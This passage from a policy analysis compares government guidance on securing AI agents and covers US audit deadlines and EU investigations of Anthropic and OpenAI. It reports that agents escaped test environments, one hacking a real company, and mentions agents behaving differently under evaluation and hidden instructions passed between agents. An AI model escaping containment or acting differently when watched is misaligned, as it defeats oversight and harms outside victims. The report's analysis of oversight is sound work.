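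The accord now has deadlines. Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The companies have no statutory duty to meet these commitments. A company that falsely claimed in public to have kept them could face a case for deceiving customers, but this is only a possibility so far.

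The task force could base the minimum standards on the October practices. It may have less help from CISA, one of the agencies that wrote them, because CISA was absent from the government's latest AI security project in early October (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

The quality of an outside audit depends on the auditor. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few little-known nonprofits and research organisations, and ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity firms. A thorough audit probably needs both kinds of skill, because established firms have more experience of investigating break-ins and specialists in AI testing may be better at recognising an agent that behaves differently under evaluation.

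In a letter, Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing, including tests of whether models can evade a sandbox. Johnson (2026) covered the letter on 14 October in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. Two days later, the agencies published their guidance, which is voluntary.

### The European investigations and the research exemption

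The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026 over their agents' escapes from test environments, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December that Reuters relayed. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026).

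Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*).

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover these tests, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of an AI system or model before its developer puts it on the market or into service.

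The exemption clearly suits a test of an unreleased model, but it protects a company much less if the model was already on sale and customers were using it.

The other is an exception within the exemption: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." The Act defines such testing as trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. An agent that hacks a real company is acting in the real world, but Anthropic and OpenAI could say that they meant to stay inside a simulation and that the escape was an accident. The definition seems to support that argument. Even if it succeeds, the exemption requires research to comply with other EU law, so it wouldn't excuse an offence under, say, data protection rules.

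If the exemption covers the escapes, the AI Act would barely cover some of the riskiest work with agents, such as tests with a model's safeguards switched off. The main guidance for that work would then be voluntary advice from the US and Australia. The investigations concern developers, so a business that only bought an agent from either company has no obvious reason to expect to be investigated.

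### Which readers the agencies had in mind

Taiwan's ACS wrote for individuals and ordinary offices, who can follow most of its advice with a spare computer, a few new accounts and some time. The Five Eyes agencies name government, critical infrastructure and industry as their readers. "Industry" could include small businesses such as bakeries, but these are unlikely to have anyone who can set up cryptographic proofs for each privileged request.

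The NCSC's interim advice falls between the two. It suits a small software company that builds an environment for agents better than it does a small company that only buys one.

When the NSA announced the American practices, it called them particularly important for people who defend national security systems and the defence industry. They may well deploy highly capable agents without training any, and will have to work out for themselves which practices apply to them.

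Most organisations will buy their agents ready-made, so the largest group of likely users is one that few of these documents put first. Heaton, a technology consultant who sells AI reviews to businesses, turns the NCSC's advice into questions for suppliers. Besides asking about the product's network level, a buyer can ask:

- Whose identity does the agent use, and can it have its own?
- What does the product log, and can the customer see it?
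- How does the customer turn it off?

A supplier should be able to answer all four questions in a short email. The NCSC could usefully include a list like this in its formal guidance.

### What the documents leave out

The table compares four documents on nine subjects. "Partly" means a document mentions the subject but gives too little guidance to act on it fully.

| Subject | Five Eyes guidance | NCSC interim advice | US October guidance | ACS advice |
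|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities among controls | No ranking | Partly: decide autonomy first, then controls | Ordered by stage of an incident | Short list, with isolation first |
| Measurable thresholds | None | Partly: levels of isolation | Organisations set their own severity scores | None |
| Cost | None | Not reported | No practice on it | None |
| Small organisations | No separate advice | Included among readers | Not the main readers | Simple enough for them |
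| Agents run by suppliers | Partly: advice on choosing products and components | Not reported | Partly: mentions supply chain risk | Only add-on skills |
| Other organisations' agents | Partly: authenticate them and check third-party agents | Partly: make agents traceable | Partly: keep agents to intended channels | None |
| Outside victims | None | Partly: make agents traceable | Reporting channel and coordination | None |
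| Duties on model developers | Advice on training and testing | Not reported | Main readers, but voluntary | None |
| Date for revision | None | Will be replaced, no date reported | Version 1.0, with changes expected | None |

The most important gap in the Five Eyes guidance, in practice, is its lack of priorities. Its four main parts contain more than 100 recommendations, including 14 on monitoring and auditing. Someone with a day to secure an agent can't tell from the document whether to spend it on permissions or on "agent reputation and trust scoring". The agencies call least privilege critical, but they list it among ten recommendations on privileges and authentication. A first page listing five things to do first would have helped many readers.

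The gap in the advice on agents run by suppliers is nearly as serious. A dental practice might use a booking agent that its software supplier hosts. The supplier chooses the model, holds the keys and keeps the logs, so the practice can't put the agent in a sandbox or cut its connection to the model. The practice needs a contract that lets it see the logs and suspend the agent, and that requires the supplier to report incidents promptly. The Five Eyes agencies tell buyers to consult the agencies' design advice when choosing a product. This helps before the purchase but less once the agent is in use.

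Suppose the dental agent negotiates payments with an insurer's agent. The Five Eyes agencies recommend mutual authentication, in which each side proves its identity before exchanging messages. This keeps out impostors, but the insurer's real agent could still send a wrong price or pass on a hidden instruction. The advice should at least tell readers to treat messages from another organisation's agent as untrusted text. It also doesn't cover who bears the loss if the two agents agree on something neither organisation wanted, though a security advisory can reasonably leave that to contract law.

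The missing revision dates would be easy to add. The NCSC had to add to its first post after three months, and models have improved considerably since then. A reader in 2027 won't know whether the Five Eyes agencies still stand by their rule on low-risk tasks or haven't yet updated it. This is a bigger problem if a contract cites the guidance, because the two sides may later disagree about which version applies. NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, which may eventually put the American practices in a more permanent document.

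The Five Eyes guidance also ends at daily operation, with no stage for retiring an agent. When the dental practice changes supplier, the old agent may still have access to the calendar and hold patients' details in its memory. NCSC Ireland's *NCSC AI risk assessment 2026* (2026) says organisations must secure systems nearing the end of their use as rigorously as live ones. For the practice, that means cancelling the agent's accounts and keys and getting the old supplier to confirm that it has deleted the data.

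Other omissions are easier to defend. Costs vary so much between a home user and a bank that a general figure would mislead both. An advisory can't impose duties on model developers, which requires a law such as the AI Act. The case for leaving out numerical thresholds is weaker. A fixed limit on an agent's spending would suit few organisations, but the agencies could have given two or three worked examples of tasks that do and don't count as low-risk. Leaving out harm to outsiders is understandable in advice for someone running a household calendar. It is much less understandable in guidance for governments and critical infrastructure, whose agents can harm people who never chose to use them.
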